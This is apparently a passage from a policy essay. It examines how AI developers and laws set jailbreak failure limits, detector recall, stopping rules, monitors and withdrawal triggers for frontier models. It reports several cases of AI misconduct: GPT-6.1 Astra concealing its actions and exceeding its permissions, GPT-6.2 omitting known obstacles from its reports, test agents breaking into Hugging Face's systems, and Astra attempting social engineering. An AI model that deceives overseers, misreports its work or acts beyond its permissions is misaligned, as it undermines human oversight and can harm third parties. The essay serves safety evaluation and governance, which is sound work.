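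| Chances follow a Beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 19 | 5% | 84% |
| Every query has an independent 5% chance on each attempt | 5% | 99.4% |

A system that meets the limit could therefore protect 95% of its restricted information from a persistent user, or almost none of it. If the limit instead applied to a set of 100 attempts, each equally likely to succeed, the model could answer no more than about one attempt in 1,950. Two testers could read the rule in ways that differ by a factor of nearly 100.

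*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI also didn't specify whether the rate applied with or without jailbreaks. A model that refuses 99% of plain requests could pass easily without jailbreaks and fail badly with them. The commentary argues that covering jailbreaks would put the plan on the right track but still leave it ineffective.

The choice of judge could also decide the result. When Gao compared four judges on identical responses, the reported attack success rate ranged from 3% to 53%, so the same system would have passed with one judge and failed with another. xAI didn't define an "answer", so a judge might count any response that isn't a refusal, or only a correct and detailed one. The framework also allowed xAI's models to answer dangerous requests if the user was vetted or the information was easy to find online, but xAI didn't say whether these answers counted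 towards the limit.

The rule also set one limit for all restricted queries, so a model could pass even if it often answered the most dangerous ones. Separate limits would prevent this, as with scams and ransomware.

Sampling error is the easiest gap to fix. A model that answers 4 of 100 test queries has a measured rate of 4%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. A rule that compared the upper bound with the limit would fail this model. If a model answers none of the queries, 59 independent queries are enough to support a rate below 5% with 95% confidence, so a small laboratory could run the test.

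### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 replaced that approach in February 2026. Version 3.4, the July 2026 amendment, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

One threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. The industry recommendation is that developers of such models make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The policy doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a required number of hours to find a jailbreak.

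Anthropic's plan includes detectors "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". This standard is relative, and the policy doesn't say how to measure robustness. The initial classifiers had an average recall of about 95% on a prepared set of attacks, but a participant in the public challenge found a universal jailbreak within a week. A new detector could have higher recall but less resistance to universal jailbreaks, or the reverse.

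Anthropic has also set a relative standard for its red team. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic reports that it reached the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Reaching the goal shows that the company can search as thoroughly as those participants, but the goal doesn't limit how many jailbreaks the search may find before a release.

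Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve it. An outside review is required when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

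What Anthropic must do about a highly capable model also depends on its competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it must delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.
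- In other cases the policy requires no delay, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider one.

The most dangerous case may be a close race in which some competitors have weak safeguards. That case falls outside both commitments to delay.

### A number that still needs judgement

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for models to replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. Another is for AI progress to reach double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

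Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define. Its log of amendments explains that "doubling" could have meant a doubling of either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers (Anthropic, 2026). The company settled on the pace of progress in April and revised the threshold again in July. Under the July version, a large acceleration from AI no longer counts if other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall rate flat.

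The definition was also hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. A system card dated the previous day said that its newest released model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that the two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

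The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anyone with access to the company's records could easily verify the delay. It limits the speed of development but isn't evidence that a model is safe.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

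The frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 also rely mainly on capability thresholds. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without further safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

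| Framework | Threshold | Who decides | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, June 2026 | Acceptable risk, with an unstated safety margin | xAI | xAI doesn't proceed |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Mostly capabilities described in words | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Delay in two competitive situations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | No release at High until safeguards are sufficient; Critical also requires safeguards during development |
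| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capability levels | An internal governance body, which reviews a safety case | No general release until that body finds the case adequate |

Each company assesses its own safeguards, and none of the four frameworks sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum recall. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's written rules for release are firmer than Anthropic's, but each company still decides what counts as "sufficient" or "adequate". OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

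### Guidance on judging safeguards

AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a procedure but no pass mark. A developer first defines what its safeguards must achieve and describes the safeguards it will use. It then gathers evidence that they're sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan are enough. This order helps because the requirement is fixed before the results arrive, though a developer can still write a weak requirement and meet it.

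Similarly, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets no general failure rate in its voluntary 2025 draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI, finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, compare them across models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve. Without a common standard, two companies can both claim to have strong safeguards after running tests that no one can compare. The report makes seven recommendations towards such a standard.

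### What the laws limit

California's SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for the size of a disaster. As xAI quotes the law, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

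The definition doesn't specify how probable the event must be. Annual chances of one in 100 and one in 100,000 could both be foreseeable, and people could disagree about whether the smaller one is material. The figures for harm also differ between documents. xAI's August 2025 framework focused on events with more than 100 deaths, while OpenAI's defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

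California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets its capability thresholds and assesses its safeguards, but the developer chooses both. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises 99% recall and knowingly releases a system with 90% is therefore in a worse legal position than one that promised only to use its judgement, which gives companies a reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks.

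New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach of published frameworks and disclosure. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring developers to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. For each systemic risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, mainly in terms of a model's capabilities, and explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must also include a safety margin to allow for uncertainty in the evaluations and for safeguards that prove less effective than expected.

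A signatory could meet this requirement for a detector by comparing the upper confidence bound on the detector's miss rate with a fixed limit. The Code doesn't prescribe this calculation or the size of the margin, so a signatory can also justify its margin in words, as xAI's current framework does.

A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must take appropriate measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, so the provider's own judgement of acceptable risk is no longer necessarily final. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

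### Why developers avoid fixed numbers

Anthropic mainly argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to specify the right tests in advance. When it stopped using prespecified evaluations in 2024, it said they could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger required. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It later also found lists of required safeguards "overly rigid".

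Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer, so that testing would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level of ability. The company later admitted that some of its evaluations weren't designed to establish this buffer, because its methods couldn't predict it with confidence. Dropping the buffer was reasonable, because a requirement that nobody can measure gives false reassurance.

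That argument is weaker for safeguard failure rates, because counting how many of 3,000 specified attacks get past a detector is easier than predicting how capable a much larger model will be. Judges can misclassify results and the count doesn't cover new attacks, but a company can run the test today and repeat it on the next version.

Anthropic's second argument is that if one company pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. This could justify releasing a system that misses a fixed limit, but it isn't a reason to leave the limit unpublished. A company could report that it had missed its limit and explain why it released the system anyway.

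Critics object most to the loss of the commitment to stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, anticipates this objection and argues that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions mentioned doing so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. That is true, but when a company has to revise a public commitment before breaking it, outsiders have a clear change to question.

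*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls xAI's numerical limits "near-meaningless" because meeting them provides little evidence of safety. The gaps in the 1-in-20 rule support that view, though most of them exist because the rule doesn't specify test conditions.

Anthropic concedes that a "strong argument" may mean very different things to different developers, and says that third parties would ideally decide which arguments are adequate. A company could also reduce this ambiguity on its own by publishing, before each release, the number of attempts, the attacker's access, the accuracy required of the judge and the highest failure rate it will accept. It could change all four for the next model as attacks and tests improve, but not for the current model after seeing its results.

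## Stopping a release and withdrawing a system

A company that publishes a failure limit before a release has committed itself to a number, but not yet to an action. A stopping rule supplies the action, and it needs five parts:

1. A test fixed in advance, including the attacks, the number of attempts, the judge and the limit.
2. A named decision-maker who can stop the release and doesn't answer for the launch date.
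3. A default for inconclusive results.
4. Conditions for resuming that an outsider could check.
5. A trigger that reopens the decision after release.

Test results will often be inconclusive, and the outcome then depends on whether the default is to release the system or hold it back. Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 1% and the test consists of 1,000 independent attacks. If three or fewer succeed, the whole 95% Wilson interval is below the limit, and if 17 or more succeed, all of it is above. With four to 16 successes, the interval includes the limit, so the test doesn't establish whether the system is safe. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would land in that range nearly three quarters of the time. A rule that requires the upper confidence bound to be below the limit would then hold the system back until a larger test settled the question, while a rule that requires proof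 of danger to stop a release would let it through.

In August 2026, OpenAI twice decided that a possible danger was enough reason to act. Its framework requires extra safeguards for a model with "Critical" cyber capability, even during development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, Astra, and the company acted without waiting for confirmation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar rule for monitoring. When OpenAI's monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

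OpenAI's conditions for resuming were less precise. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment", but did not specify how much. An inspector could, however, verify its requirement that certain workloads run in isolation from the internet.

### Retesting until the system passes

A developer whose system fails a test will usually change something and try again. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time and the test requires 300 independent trials without a failure. The system passes with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If the changes between tests make no real difference, the chance of at least one pass in k tests is

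1 − (1 − 0.049)ᵏ

That is 10% for two tests, 22% for five and 40% for ten.

A pass means less when a system can be retested until it passes. Suppose half of all candidate systems fail 1% of the time and the other half fail 0.1% of the time. With one test each, 4.9% of the worse systems and 74% of the better ones pass, so about 6% of the systems that pass are the worse kind. With up to ten tests each, 40% of the worse systems and practically all of the better ones pass, so the worse kind make up 28% of the systems that pass.

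Banning retests would be too harsh. The better system in this example fails its first test 26% of the time, and a developer that has repaired a real fault needs a way to show it.

A retest needs new attacks. If three of 300 attacks succeed and the developer blocks those three, a rerun of the same 300 will show no failures, but the system may still fail against nearly 1% of new attacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no material regressions on the known jailbreaks that OpenAI reran. However, the company's searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations against them.

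Using fresh attacks doesn't remove the 40% problem, because that calculation already assumes independent tests. The developer also has to make each test stricter than the last. One method gives a system whose failure rate is at the limit a 2.5% chance of passing the first test, a 1.25% chance of passing the second, and half the previous chance for each later test. These chances add up to less than 5% however many tests the developer runs. With a limit of 1%, the first test requires 368 trials without a failure, the second 437, the third 505 and the tenth 988. A system that fails 0.1% of the time still has a 69% chance of passing the first test and a 96% chance of passing at least one of the first three.

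This schedule works only if nobody can hide a test. Testers therefore need to register each run's system version, attacks and judge before it starts, and record how it ended. If the developer abandons a run after two early failures, it counts as a failed run, and a rerun with a more lenient judge counts as another try. Tests of intermediate versions during training count as tries only if a pass could have led to a release. Because the developer gains from leaving out a failure, the record is more credible if an outside body keeps both it and the unused attacks.

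### GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it tightened isolation and monitoring. Agents that it was running through a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI also paused any internal work on its Astra model that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, but capability tests had raised concerns about it.

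The threshold for Critical is defined in words. A model meets it if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

The measurements were open to interpretation. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI warned that the model's memory of past vulnerabilities may have inflated the score. In a test supervised by OpenAI's experts, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a version of a widely used browser that lacked some protections, then another 12 hours to break out of the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful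 attack on a fully hardened target. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

That decision was about what the model could do. Whether the safeguards were good enough was a separate question, and here OpenAI published several failure rates but no limit to compare them with:

- On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, the model alone refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had designed the prompts to beat earlier models, so the gap probably overstates the improvement.
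- SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones.
- Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

An internal safety group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The company had already restarted its large training run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. Since no pass mark is public, outsiders can't tell whether a refusal rate of 85% instead of 91.5% would have delayed the launch.

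### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes didn't disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the task it had permission for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The public accounts don't give a failure rate for the model or a numerical threshold for release.

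OpenAI stopped the release of only one version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to keep the same base model, look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour and use further training to reward the right behaviour. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting the models off from the internet.

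GPT-6.2 is in effect a retest, and its results were mixed. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. That resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the new models also resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries in response.

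GPT-6.2 may well have been better than GPT-6.1 on both counts, and failing to mention an obstacle is less serious than exceeding one's permissions. But without a failure rate for each version and a stated limit, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.2 met the existing standard or OpenAI changed the standard.

### Claude Fable 5

In the clearest withdrawal of the year, a US government directive suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched in June, after researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards.

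Access returned worldwide after about two weeks. By then Anthropic had trained its classifier against the reported technique, but that change doesn't show that the safeguards had exceeded a failure rate set in advance.

### Do thresholds stop releases?

| Stop in 2026 | What prompted it | Limit fixed beforehand | What preceded resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | The Hugging Face break-in | No published number | Tighter isolation and monitoring |
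| Slower work on GPT-6 Astra | Capability tests and expert assessment | A capability level in words | A judgement that safeguards were sufficient |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal alignment tests | A bar with no published figure | No release; GPT-6.2 took its place |
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 | A technique found by outside researchers, then a government directive | No maximum failure rate in Anthropic's policy | A classifier against that technique |

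None of these stops is known to have followed a numerical failure rate set in advance. Only the slowdown on Astra followed a published threshold of any kind.

On a favourable reading, that case shows thresholds working as intended. OpenAI had defined the dangerous level of capability in writing before any of its models came near it, and it halted non-compliant work at the first sign that Astra might have reached it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this could be the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. A developer without a threshold could have argued about the meaning of each new result until the launch date. Because the definition was in writing, OpenAI also had to decide in public whether Astra met it.

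A sceptic would object that the threshold called for safeguards but left OpenAI to judge them. The release began 27 days after the first warning and two days after OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, called the launch irresponsible. It cited tests by AISI in which Astra wrote malicious code and attempted social engineering to solve a task, in a setting similar to those in which the summer's incidents occurred. In OpenAI's own simulation of such a setting, Astra had not tried to break into the surrounding systems. Under a stopping rule with a cautious default, this conflict between tests would have been a reason to wait.

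The Astra case can't settle the dispute, because the threshold and the break-in came within weeks of each other and OpenAI cited both as reasons for slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. The two companies had no common number that could have shown whether they faced different risks or judged similar risks differently.

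The public record is also a biased sample. Stops make news, but when a model is released despite failing an internal limit, the public may never learn of the failure. Counting stops therefore can't show how often limits work, for the same reason that labels on flagged cases can't show a detector's recall. To measure that, an outside body would need to see every limit, test result and release decision, including approvals.

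Unlike a fixed number, judgement lets people respond to faults that nobody thought to test for. The shelving of GPT-6.1 is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on judgement at a commercial cost. A company can easily combine the two approaches by setting a number at which a release must stop and leaving the decision-maker free to stop it sooner.

### Triggers after release

A universal jailbreak is the most obvious trigger for a shutdown, but testers should verify a report of one first. They can try the reported technique on new requests and measure whether the answers are still useful. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks and has a response team on duty around the clock. A rating would become a trigger if each level had a deadline. For example, the company would have to restrict access if it couldn't patch the most severe kind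 of jailbreak within 24 hours.

The deadline matters because harm accumulates until the weakness is fixed. When attackers make 200 attempts a day with a technique that works half the time, they succeed about four times if the patch takes an hour and 1,400 times if it takes two weeks. Delays in monitoring add up too. OpenAI's internal rule aims for an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring surfaces concerning activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could carry on for an hour even when everyone keeps to the schedule.

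A trigger also works only where the system is monitored. For Astra's public release, OpenAI runs a monitor while the agent works that can pause or end a conversation, but it warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some requests made through the company's API, the monitor can flag a conversation but can't automatically pause it.

Falling recall is harder to detect than a single jailbreak. Suppose a detector had 95% recall at launch and the developer wants to act if recall drops below 90%. One month, reviewers find 100 harmful cases in a random sample of traffic, and the detector had flagged 88 of them. The Wilson interval for recall is 80% to 93%, so a rule that requires a confirmed drop below 90% would not trigger. A rule that requires only a possible drop would have triggered even with 95 cases flagged, since the interval would then start at 89%. It makes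 sense to use both rules, taking a larger sample when a drop is possible and imposing restrictions once it is confirmed.

Repeating a check every month makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of one, an unchanged detector has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Splitting the 5% among the year's checks fixes this, as does a running score like the one in Singh's revocable certificates.

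Developers can also set a trigger based on an attack success rate that they measure themselves after release. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test of whether attackers could extract a model's hidden reasoning, which they could use to train a copy without the safeguards. The average attack success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The test is better evidence than one using a fixed set of prompts because the attackers adapted to the defence, but both the model and its safeguards changed between the two figures. The 54% result led to a repair, but it didn't test a stopping rule because OpenAI doesn't give a rate at which it would have restricted the earlier system.

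### Staged access

Stopping a system completely takes it away from everyone, including people who use it for defence. Staged access instead restricts the dangerous abilities and extends them to one group of users at a time. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that Astra went first to businesses so they could address vulnerabilities. A separate programme, Daybreak Blue, gives verified security professionals more help than other users.

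OpenAI tested Astra on tasks that asked for a working demonstration of a software flaw, which defenders use to decide what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Even with Daybreak Blue's extra access, it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests. In the risk calculation, staging access lowers the number of malicious attempts that reach the dangerous abilities, while the detector's miss rate can stay the same.

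This protection depends on the vetting. OpenAI's threat model includes attackers who take over a trusted user's account, and individual members must turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. For accounts it rates as higher risk, the company has the model refuse a wider range of requests.

Finding no misuse in the first stage of a release is weak evidence that the next stage is safe to open. If reviewers check 3,000 random tasks from vetted users and find no misuse, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the misuse rate, but only for users the developer chose because they were unlikely to attack. Before widening access, the developer needs a new red-team test under the next stage's conditions, with its own failure-rate limit.

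A developer can also tighten restrictions after a bad result. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with stricter default limits on cybersecurity help and, according to Infobae, acknowledged that it is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Such limits disadvantage legitimate users, but less than withdrawing the model would, and the developer can reverse them.

None of these measures works once anyone can download the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies from other people's computers or force their owners to install a new classifier, so the last decision it can enforce is whether to release the model.
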